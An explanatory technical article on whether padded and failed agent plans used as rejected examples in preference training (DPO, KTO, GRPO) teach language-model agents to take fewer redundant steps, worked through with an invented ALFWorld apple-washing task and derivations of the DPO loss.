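# Whether failed and padded plans, used as negative examples, teach language models to plan efficiently

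## How plans become preference pairs, and what makes a plan inefficient

A language model can work as an agent. It reads a task, proposes an action, reads what a program or a simulated world returns, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Agents often take unnecessary steps. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on how agents use tools, examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as web search. In 82.8% of the attempts, at least one tool call could have been deleted or merged with its neighbour. Across all attempts, 68.0% of the calls could have been removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

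Developers can change an agent's habits by training it on pairs of attempts at the same task. They mark one attempt as preferred and the other as rejected, then adjust the model so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected attempt may be a failure, or a working plan that somebody padded with needless steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds as negative examples in *Growing Through Experience*, hoping to get compact plans. A model may learn to avoid waste from such examples, or it might only learn to avoid whatever marks the negatives, such as their length or wording.

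### One household task, three attempts

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built a text simulator of household chores, and their paper opens with the request to put a washed apple in the kitchen fridge. The agent types commands such as "go to", "take", "clean", "open" and "put". The simulator answers with a stock sentence, or with "Nothing happens" if the command fails or changes nothing. In their training runs an episode ends after 50 actions. Here are three invented attempts at the apple task:

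- The short trajectory, 7 actions: go to countertop 1 (where there is an apple), take apple 1, go to the sink, clean apple 1, go to the fridge, open the fridge, put apple 1 in the fridge.
- The wasteful trajectory, 9 actions: the same, except that the agent washes the clean apple a second time and then walks back to the countertop before it goes to the fridge.
- The stuck trajectory, 50 actions: the agent goes to countertop 1 and asks for "apple 2", which does not exist. Nothing happens. It repeats the command until the limit ends the episode.

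The stuck trajectory is more realistic than it looks. Shridhar and colleagues observed that the reply to a failed action contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat the failed one.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) write it as e = (u, a₁, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, aₙ), where u is the instruction, each a is an action, each o is the observation that came back, and n is the length. The plan is only the sequence of actions.

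A trajectory succeeds if it satisfies a goal predicate, a condition on the state of the world that software can check. ALFWorld stores its state as a list of facts, for instance that the microwave is closed and the mug is in it. *NeSyPr* (2025) uses this notation to state the goal of a cleaning task, which is that there exists an object that is a spatula, is clean, and is on a dining table. For the apple task, some apple must be clean and in the fridge. The outcome label records whether the trajectory satisfied the predicate, and ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The predicate does not include the number of actions, so the seven-step trajectory and the wasteful nine-step one both get a 1.

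Developers can turn these attempts into preference pairs in three ways.

An outcome-only pair prefers a success to a failure. This includes short over stuck, but also wasteful over stuck, where the preferred trajectory contains a pointless extra wash. Song and colleagues built such pairs by matching an expert's trajectory with the model's own attempt at the same task, and they discarded the pair if both succeeded. That rule excludes the comparison between the short and wasteful trajectories, the only one here in which both attempts reach the goal but one does unnecessary work.

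A padded negative is a rejected plan made by adding needless steps, repetitions or words. For example, one could insert the second wash and the walk back into the short trajectory and mark the result as rejected.

A cost-ranked pair holds two successful trajectories, with the lower-cost one marked as preferred. The two texts could be the same as those in a padded pair, but here an agent produced the longer one while attempting the task. Inserted steps may carry traces of the insertion, such as a favourite type of repetition, that an agent's own detours lack. However, cost-ranked pairs can penalize bad luck. If one agent looks on the countertop first and finds the apple, while another opens three drawers first, the pair ranks the second agent's search lower even if neither had any reason to expect the apple in one place over the other.

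### What the training methods do with the attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as maximum likelihood on fixed data, in which training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the examples. For agents, Song and colleagues count only the tokens the model has to produce, which are its reasoning and actions, and skip the instruction and the simulator's replies. If the data includes both successful apple trajectories, the model learns to copy both, including the second wash. To favour the short one, a developer has to leave the wasteful one out. The stuck trajectory is of no use because this method has no way to mark an example as one to avoid.

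Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, each update raises the log probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Both are measured against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on people's preferences and then optimized the language model against it, a stage that DPO skips. DPO acts on whatever differs between the two texts and has no information about why somebody preferred one of them.

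Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, mark each example as desirable or undesirable, so n preference pairs can become 2n single examples. The method then raises the probability of desirable texts and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. It tolerates imbalanced data, and in their experiments it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. If the marks are outcome labels, the wasteful trajectory in the apple task counts as desirable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, mark attempts by step count as well as reward, treating those with fewer than seven steps as desirable and those with more than seven as undesirable.

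Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes trains a model on attempts it makes during training. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function replaces the reward model and returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model generates several solutions to one question, the checker grades each 1 or 0, and the update makes the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely. If the checker is the goal predicate, a short trajectory and a wasteful one that both reach the goal earn the same reward.

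So none of the four methods, in its plain form, has a term for needless steps. A developer who wants the short trajectory to be directly preferred over the wasteful one has to choose or label the examples accordingly.

### Tokens, steps and redundant actions

Chen and colleagues distinguish step-level efficiency, which means using few tokens per step, from trajectory-level efficiency, which means taking few steps per task. The number of steps matters separately because each step may call an outside service, with its own delay and price, however few tokens the model uses. The two kinds of efficiency can also move in opposite directions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used an average of 840 tokens and 6.38 steps per attempt after imitation training. After DEPO, a variant of KTO with a bonus for efficient successes, it used 633 tokens and 7.80 steps.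 Whether that model became more efficient depends on whether tokens or steps matter more to the user. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also reports that, as reasoning effort changes, waste can develop differently in a model's internal reasoning and in its visible actions.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) offers a usable test for redundancy in written reasoning. The test applies only to reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and it counts as redundant everything after the point where the same model could already have given that answer.

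Actions need a different test, because an action also changes the world and brings back information. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, a paper on memory for agents, call an action redundant if it meets three conditions together: it reveals no new information, it causes no change of state that matters to the task, and it satisfies no precondition for a later step. They sort such actions into five categories, to which the apple task supplies examples:

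- Re-observation gathers facts that the agent has already seen. The walk back to the countertop belongs here.
- Unnecessary search goes on exploring after the agent has located its target, as when it opens drawers with the apple already in view.
- Unnecessary manipulation changes something irrelevant or undoes progress, for example by taking the washed apple out of the fridge again.
- A failed retry attempts the same thing again without dealing with the cause of the failure. Nearly all of the stuck trajectory consists of these.
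- A repeated operation re-applies an effect that still holds, like the second wash.

Separate rules cover borderline cases. If the agent still hasn't found the apple it is looking for, checking a drawer it already found empty counts as re-observation. Opening other drawers after finding the apple counts as unnecessary search. Pulling again at a locked door without fetching the key is a failed retry, while opening a door that is already open is a repeated operation.

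A drawer that the agent opens for no reason may well contain things it did not know about, so the definition's first condition, read literally, would not count the action as redundant. Elsewhere in the paper, Ding and colleagues say that a redundant action neither advances a pending subgoal nor resolves an uncertainty that the task requires the agent to resolve. That wording fits the five categories better.

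Two warnings from Ding and colleagues matter for anyone who builds negative examples. First, repetition can be necessary. A task with several objects calls for several "take" commands in a row, mining or waiting may require the same command many times, and it often makes sense to look again after something has changed. A retry is also legitimate once the agent has removed the obstacle. Second, an action should be judged only by what the agent could know before it acted. An agent that opens three empty drawers while looking for the apple has wasted nothing by this standard, even though a shorter route existed.

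Classical planning, the older field in which programs search for action sequences in fully described worlds, tests for waste after a plan is complete. Under the standard definition, given in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), a group of steps is redundant if the plan remains valid without it, and a plan with no such group is "perfectly justified". Suppose the agent sets the apple down in the sink and picks it up again. Removing either action alone breaks the plan, but removing both does not, so a checker that tries single actions would miss the waste. *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about planning, notes that testing one action or one consecutive pair is computationally easy, but that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm for it is fast in every case.

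The planner's test removes the three empty drawers, while the test of Ding and colleagues keeps them. This difference affects how to read the opening 68.0% figure from *CARE-PO*, because judging which calls one could remove without breaking the evidence chain requires knowing the answer. Some of those calls may have been sensible searches at the time. Cost-ranked pairs have the same hindsight bias.

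A low share of redundant actions doesn't prove that an agent is good either. On ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, Ding and colleagues found that 9.45% of their own agent's actions were redundant, compared with 4.66% for a rival agent called PABU. But their agent completed 83.5% of the tasks, while PABU completed 61.5%. They argue that PABU's attempts ended before the long stretches in which redundant actions usually accumulate.

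### Three ways to count steps

Most experiments don't classify actions one by one. They count steps, and there are three counts in use.

Steps over all attempts is the mean number of actions per task, failures included. Steps over successes is the mean over successful attempts only. If p is the success rate, s the mean length of successes and f the mean length of failures, then

steps over all attempts = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

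When failed attempts run until they hit a step limit, f is large, and the overall mean falls whenever the agent fails less often, even if no successful plan gets shorter. Chen and colleagues' results for a Qwen model on BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, show how large this effect can be. The last column is calculated from the other three using the formula above.

| Training | Success rate | Steps over all attempts | Steps over successes | Steps over failures (computed) |
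|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.58 | 22.81 | 5.67 | about 46 |
| DEPO | 0.75 | 16.67 | 7.03 | about 46 |

The fall in the mean number of steps from 22.81 to 16.67 is the 26.9% reduction given in the paper's abstract. All of it comes from failing less often, because failures were about equally long under both methods and successes became longer. Had the success rate risen to 0.75 with the lengths of successes and failures unchanged, the overall mean would have dropped further, to about 15.9.

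The second model solves more tasks than the first, and its average steps over successes may be higher because the additional tasks need more steps, not because DEPO made this model's plans worse. If it still solved everything the first one solved, in the same number of steps, an average of about 12 steps on the newly solved tasks would account for the entire rise. Steps over successes covers a different set of tasks for each model, so the averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

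Failures can also lower the overall mean. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a paper on robot planning, cautions that a failed run can end early, so a low mean over all runs does not by itself show efficiency. In Chen and colleagues' table, for example, one DeepSeek model averaged 3.09 steps on WebShop, fewer than any other model they tested there, but completed no purchase successfully.

The remaining count keeps only tasks on which the compared models had the same outcome, usually tasks that all of them solved. *Fara-1.5* (2026) applies it to three sizes of an agent that operates a computer. The smaller models took more steps on average, but the paper attributes most of the gap to their higher failure rate. On tasks that all three solved, the distributions of steps were very similar. Comparing agents on the same tasks can also reverse a finding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) did this with coding agents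 and found that those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

Matching is the fairest of the three counts for measuring waste, but it can exclude many tasks. When Ding and colleagues compared how four agents' inputs grew on the tasks that all four had solved, only 45 of 200 tasks were left. The tasks left by such a filter are mostly ones that even the weakest agent can do, where there may be little waste to remove.

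## What the training objective can teach about efficiency

The DPO loss is simple enough that we can work out on paper what a model can learn from a given kind of pair. Rafailov and colleagues start their derivation from a reward.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Suppose each trajectory e for a task has a reward r(e). Write π(e) for the probability that the model in training produces e, and ref(e) for the same probability under the reference model. The objective asks for a high reward but charges for leaving the reference model:

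average of r(e) − β × KL(π, ref)

Both parts of the objective are averages over trajectories that the model itself produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(e)/ref(e)]. It is zero if π and ref agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes π for differing from ref.

To find the best π, define a new distribution:

opt(e) = ref(e) × exp(r(e)/β) / Z

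Z, the sum of ref(e) × exp(r(e)/β) over all trajectories for the task, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substitution turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π, opt). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = opt. The ideal model multiplies each trajectory's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

DPO runs this backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(e) = β log[opt(e)/ref(e)] + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, puts the probability that somebody prefers trajectory e⁺ to trajectory e⁻ at σ(r(e⁺) − r(e⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Both trajectories belong to the same task, so β log Z drops out of the difference, and only the two models' probabilities remain. Now put π in the place of opt and write r̂(e) for β log[π(e)/ref(e)], the "implicit reward". The loss for one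 pair is

loss = −log σ(r̂(e⁺) − r̂(e⁻))

and its gradient is

−β × σ(r̂(e⁻) − r̂(e⁺)) × [∇ log π(e⁺) − ∇ log π(e⁻)].

The terms in the bracket raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, and the σ factor gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. This factor starts at 0.5, when the two models are identical. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with the bracketed terms but without the σ factor, it answered requests to summarise Reddit posts by repeating the word "when" over and over.

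An agent's trajectory also contains responses from its environment. These have the same probability whichever model is acting, so they cancel in the ratio π(e)/ref(e). *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the loss only on the agent's own tokens.

Z cancels less readily when an agent chooses one action at a time, because each state has its own constant and two trajectories pass through different states. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that for text, all but the constant for the shared starting point cancel, provided each token leads to its next state with certainty. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the constants do not cancel in tasks of several turns, and replaces the penalty with one on how often the agent visits each state and takes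 each action there. The simpler derivation fits a simulator that always responds to the same commands in the same way, with the apple in the same place for both attempts, but not a website whose responses vary at random.

### Why short and long successes keep their old ratio

Take a short success S and a long success L at the same task. At the optimum,

opt(S)/opt(L) = ref(S)/ref(L) × exp((r(S) − r(L))/β).

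If the reward depends only on reaching the goal, r(S) equals r(L), so the last factor is 1 and the old ratio stays the same. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses such a reward for finding paths in a graph, where every valid path earns the same amount regardless of length.

Suppose the reference model succeeds in 8 steps on 30% of its attempts, succeeds in 14 steps on another 20%, and fails after 30 steps on the remaining 50%. It averages 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.5 × 30 = 20.2 steps over all attempts and 10.4 steps over successes. Suppose also that training multiplies the odds of success by nine, which corresponds to a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure, and a β of about 0.46. Short successes then rise to 54% of attempts, long ones rise to 36%, and failures drop to 10%. The average over all attempts falls to 12.4 steps, but the average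 over successes stays at 10.4 because three out of five successes are short both before and after training.

The default β of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used would give a stronger push, multiplying the odds by about 22,000 and almost eliminating failure, but two in five successes would still take 14 steps.

If the 14-step successes are also treated as negatives, with the same reward as failures, only the short successes get the factor of nine. The average length of a successful plan falls to 8.4 steps, but the success rate reaches only 85% instead of 90%, because some of the probability that had gone to long successes now stays with failures. A larger factor, of about 14.3, would bring the success rate back to 90%, but it would also move the model further from the reference, raising the divergence from 0.37 to 0.68.

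A graded reward can penalize extra steps without scoring a working plan as low as a failed one. *PlanPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for training agents, divides the reward by the number of steps only when an attempt succeeds. If that reward is used in the formula above and scaled so that an 8-step success again gets a factor of nine, a 14-step success gets a factor of about 3.5. PlanPO compares attempts within a group and does not solve this formula, so the last column of the table illustrates its reward and doesn't predict its results.

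| | Reference model | Reward for the goal only | 14-step successes as negatives | Reward divided by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-step successes | 30% | 54% | 79% | 69% |
| 14-step successes | 20% | 36% | 6% | 18% |
| 30-step failures | 50% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Steps over all attempts | 20.2 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Steps over successes | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

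The table also doesn't account for differences between tasks. If a task has no solution shorter than 14 steps, a rule that marks every 14-step success as negative doesn't reward the model even for the shortest solution. A cost-ranked pair avoids this problem because it compares two successes at the same task.

### How far real training may stray from this optimum

The calculation assumes that the reward depends only on the goal, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the model can take on any distribution over trajectories. The result also holds without the exponential. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out the optimum for a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction. At that optimum, a strategy's new probability is its old probability times β/(c − reward), where c is the same for all strategies, so two strategies with equal rewards again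 keep the same ratio of probabilities.

Training with DPO on finite data may not lead to this optimum. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward of 1 beats a reward of 0 in only 73% of comparisons, but in outcome-only pairs the successful plan always wins. No finite difference in reward fits such data exactly, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The result then depends on when the developer stops training, the learning rate, and how many pairs contain each kind of success. None of these factors consistently favors the short plan, but they can still shift the ratio.

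Training can also make a model collapse onto a few kinds of valid output. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is a risk when β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is small and the model cannot represent the ideal optimum. Any gain in the share of valid outputs then eventually outweighs closeness to the original model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts. If only one way to succeed remains, it may not be the short one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable score per outcome, the likelier of two equally rewarded outcomes gains probability faster. A model that usually succeeds by the long route would then become more wasteful, even though its successful plans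 all satisfy the goal predicate.

The formula also cannot raise the probability of a plan that the reference model never produces, because it only multiplies the reference model's probabilities. In practice, a network can generalise through its shared parameters to plans it never sampled, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### A padded copy, token by token

Padded negatives do break the tie, since the rejected plan also reaches the goal. In the padded pair from the apple task, the rejected plan adds a second wash and a walk back to the countertop. A trajectory's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Aligning the two plans' sums shows what the update does at each point.

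| Where the agent is | Action | Direct effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Up to and including the first wash | the first four actions | none |
| Just after the first wash | go to the fridge | raised |
| Just after the first wash | clean apple 1 again | lowered |
| After the second wash | go to countertop 1 | lowered |
| Back at the countertop | go to the fridge | lowered |
| At the fridge, by the short route | open the fridge, put apple 1 in the fridge | raised |
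| At the fridge, after the detour | open the fridge, put apple 1 in the fridge | lowered |

The first four actions have the same history in both texts, so their terms cancel. The second and third rows show the intended lesson, that an agent holding a clean apple should go to the fridge and not wash it again. But the rejected text continues correctly after the detour. Of the five actions whose probability the update lowers, two are redundant and three are what an agent should do at that point. If training succeeds in lowering the probability of those three, an agent that goes back to the countertop becomes less likely to go on to the fridge.

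How bad this is depends on how differently the network treats the two histories. When the agent stands at the fridge, it matters little whether it washed the apple once or twice, and if the model represents the two situations almost alike, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. The danger is greater when the detour leaves the agent somewhere the chosen plan never goes at that stage, such as back at the countertop with a clean apple. The danger also depends on how often the agent still makes detours after training, since an agent that never makes them doesn't need the recovery steps.

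The position of the padding also affects how much of the correct plan training makes less likely. This is the whole plan if the needless steps come at the start, but only the last action if they come just before it.

A developer can keep the recovery out of the loss by ending the rejected text at the last inserted action. Step-level pairs narrow the comparison further, to two possible next actions after the same history. A developer can also add trajectories that contain a detour and a good recovery, and train the model to imitate only the recovery.

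### Any feature that separates the pairs lowers the loss

Suppose f(e) counts some feature of a trajectory, such as its tokens, its repeated commands or the uses of a stock phrase, and a small change to the model adds w × f(e) to the log probability of every trajectory before rescaling. For one pair, the gap in implicit reward between the chosen trajectory e⁺ and the rejected trajectory e⁻ changes by β × w × (f(e⁺) − f(e⁻)). At the start of training the weighting factor is 0.5 for every pair, so as w increases, the loss falls at a rate of β/2 times the average difference in f between chosen and rejected trajectories. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising or lowering any feature whose average difference is not zero.

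The rejected plan in a padded pair has redundant actions, but it is also longer, repeats commands, and may contain phrases that the padding program tends to insert. Which of these differences the model learns depends on how easily its parameters can express each one. Once an easy feature has opened a gap of 4 in implicit reward, the weighting factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.018, and the pair has less than 4% of its original influence on training. If "never repeat a command" already separates every pair, the model therefore gets little further training to recognise an unnecessary search, which involves no repetition. The rule would also fail on tasks that require repetition.

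*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory and evidence on which features DPO-style training tends to use. It compares the implicit reward with an explicit one, which computes a score from the model's internal representation of a text. Both were trained on the same preferences, where the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, and both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward stayed perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time, averaged over four small models. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

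Their analysis explains how this can happen. Tokens compete for probability at each position, so when an update raises the probability of one wording, it tends to lower that of other tokens that were likely in the same place, including the first words of a paraphrase. In an agent with a fixed command language, this should matter less for the commands than for the reasoning written between them, where the same thought can be worded in many ways. The derivation assumes that the model's internal representations stay fixed, but the experimental results matched it even though the experiments did not hold them fixed. But when Razin and colleagues moved from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward did about as well as the explicit reward or better.

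The same paper shows that a model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce correct ones. The researchers trained a model on pairs in which the chosen answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model could not generate a single correct cycle. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ in implicit reward while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability was tiny before training, it may stay tiny. A model that reliably ranks short plans above their padded copies may therefore still fail to produce short plans.

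### Summed and length-normalised likelihood

DPO sums log probabilities over every token in a trajectory, so each token adds a term to the gradient. A long rejected trajectory can therefore contribute many more terms than a short chosen one.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, explain differently why length matters. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves, π(e⁺) for the chosen text and π(e⁻) for the rejected text, and find that the derivative for the chosen text is π(e⁻)/π(e⁺) times the derivative for the rejected text. Because long texts have low probabilities, they conclude that when the chosen text is longer, training concentrates on making it more likely, and the model becomes verbose. When the rejected text is longer, training concentrates on making it less likely, which need not make the short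 text more likely.

The ratio disappears, however, when we differentiate the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The loss has a large derivative with respect to a small probability, but that probability changes by a correspondingly small amount when the parameters move. This is why the gradient given earlier puts the same weight on both log probabilities. Length still has an effect through the number of terms, but the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues describe does not follow from their ratio.

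Their remedy doesn't depend on that argument. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter text, and multiplies the log probabilities of the longer text's remaining tokens by a number α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 ignores the remaining tokens. In the padded apple plan, the steps after the seventh are opening the fridge and putting the apple in. These steps are correct, while the needless ones come earlier and still count in full. The method would therefore weaken part of the penalty on recovering from the detour and keep the penalty on the detour itself. If the needless steps came at the very end of a plan, it would weaken the penalty on them instead.

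Another option is to divide each sum by the length of its text. Shi and colleagues add length normalisation to the Bradley–Terry formula because chosen and rejected trajectories often differ in length. In the padded apple example, if all actions have the same number of tokens, each chosen action has a weight of 1/7 and each rejected one a weight of 1/9. The terms for the shared prefix no longer cancel, and each of its four actions gets a net upward push of 1/7 − 1/9, a little over a fifth of the push on each of the chosen plan's last three actions. This is harmless if the prefix is efficient, but it reinforces any waste that both plans share.

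Padding that is easy to predict can also raise a plan's average log probability while lowering the sum. If a plan has seven actions with a probability of 0.5 each, adding two repetitions with a probability of 0.9 each lowers the summed log probability from −4.85 to −5.06 but raises the average per action from −0.69 to −0.56. An objective that uses a plain average without a reference model, as the DPO variant SimPO does, would initially score the padded plan higher.

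### When the chosen plan becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen texts become less probable, on average, as the loss falls. The lost probability moves to other texts, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

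In the invented example, suppose a developer trains only on pairs that prefer the 8-step success to the 14-step one. The short plan's probability drops from 30% to 20%, and the long plan's drops from 20% to 2%. The loss falls because the ratio of the short plan's probability to the long plan's has risen by a factor of 6.7. The average number of steps in successful plans also falls, from 10.4 to 8.5. But if the freed probability goes to failures, the success rate drops from 50% to 22%. No pair in this training set contains a failure, so nothing in the data counteracts that shift.

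Razin and colleagues produced such shifts by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made refusals in general less likely. Displacement can also be harmless, for instance if the probability moves to equally short plans with different wording.

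Their theory links displacement to how similarly the model represents the two texts. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen text, and H⁻ the same for the rejected text. The score is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺. When they trained on groups of pairs with different scores, the chosen texts' log probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

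The score's formula suggests that padded copies are among the pairs at risk. If the padding leaves the rest of the plan's vectors almost unchanged, H⁻ is roughly H⁺ + D, where D is the sum of the added tokens' vectors, and the score is roughly the inner product of H⁺ and D. That product is likely to be positive, since over 99% of the inner products between vectors from the two responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on a chat dataset. Razin and colleagues also noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in pairs with high scores. Their data were chat responses, so applying this to plans is an inference from the formula.

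Part of the decline may be unavoidable. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often train a model to imitate the chosen texts before DPO starts. The reference model is then fitted to those texts, and the average of log[π(e)/ref(e)] over its own output equals minus a divergence. This average is zero when DPO starts and can only fall below zero as the model changes. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the implicit reward of chosen texts stayed above zero. But Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models without that stage, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation.

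A common remedy adds an imitation term for the chosen text to the loss. Tajwar and colleagues do this, and it suits their data because the chosen trajectory is the success with the fewest turns, while the rejected one is drawn at random from failures and much slower successes. If pairs were selected by outcome alone, the imitation term would also teach any waste in the chosen trajectory. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by discarding the most similar pairs, keeping only 5% of the data. With padded negatives, a similarity filter would probably remove the most useful examples first, because a copy of the chosen plan with one inserted step isolates the waste better than any other negative.

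*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the fact that the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one. The DPO loss does not account for this because it includes only two of those texts. The paper adds a penalty that holds the combined probability of the two steady. When the pair ranks a short plan above a long one, this is close to what a developer wants, because any probability the long plan lost would go to the short one.

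### Blame for a whole trajectory

An outcome label covers the entire attempt, so if an agent takes six correct actions and then wrongly puts the apple in the microwave, the label marks all seven as part of a failure. DPO can partly separate the mistake from the correct actions. When the failed and successful attempts begin with the same history, the terms for that history cancel, and the loss depends only on the actions from the point where the attempts diverge. But if they take different routes from the beginning, nothing cancels exactly, and the update lowers the probability of sensible actions along with that of the mistake. Over many pairs, the upward and downward updates to an action should roughly balance if it is as frequent in successes as in failures.

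Rafailov and colleagues prove in *From r to Q* that DPO can represent any reward that assigns separate values to tokens, so in principle it can learn which step was at fault from labels on whole answers. As evidence, they show a few summaries of Reddit posts. In one, they changed the salary in a job offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's implicit reward for each token changed mainly at the altered words. They call this a qualitative observation that requires larger studies. Finding two false facts in a summary is also easier than finding a wasted step, which may be a good action in the wrong place.

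Redundant actions are a particular problem here because they often occur in attempts that are going well. For example, an agent can wash an apple twice only after it has found the apple and reached the sink. Most failures end before that point, so outcome-only pairs contain few failed trajectories with a second wash to offset the successful ones that include it.

Reinforcement learning has a cruder version of the problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at one task and scores each against the group's average. In its basic form, it gives every step of an attempt the same score. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1, regardless of length. If all eight succeed, every score is zero, so the scores don't favour short attempts over long ones.

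The length of an attempt can affect how much it counts in training. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts at one ALFWorld task, a success that took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens and a failure that took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, the failure gets 79.5% of the weight. They instead gave every trajectory the same total weight and counted each outcome once when computing the group's average. Success on ALFWorld rose from 73.4% to 82.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.2% to 81.2% for one with 3 billion. Results were mixed on WebShop, where successes and failures have similar lengths, so the gain on ALFWorld seems to come from reducing the weight of long failures. These figures are success rates and don't show whether the successful plans got shorter.

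### Can negative signals make output longer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that averaging the loss within each attempt creates its own incentive about length. They analyse proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that compares an answer's reward with a prediction of it. For an answer of T tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to −R/(T × (1 − λ)), where R is the final reward minus the predicted one and λ is a setting below 1. When R is negative, the loss is positive and shrinks as T grows, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens has half the loss of one of 1,000. When R is positive, the shorter answer has the lower loss. Training would therefore push the model towards longer output when it fails and shorter output when it succeeds, even with no explicit reward for length.

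To test this, they trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it could never solve. The loss fell as its answers grew longer. This fits the argument but doesn't establish what made the answers longer, because if the loss contains 1/T, it will fall whenever answers get longer, whatever the reason.

Fatemi and colleagues' argument about GRPO is more direct. If an answer has a negative score, lowering the probability of its last token reduces the loss. That token ends the answer, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. But GRPO gives no score when every attempt fails, and on four unsolvable problems the answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think the only remaining influence, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, favoured short text. So failure lengthens output under GRPO only if some attempts in the group succeed.

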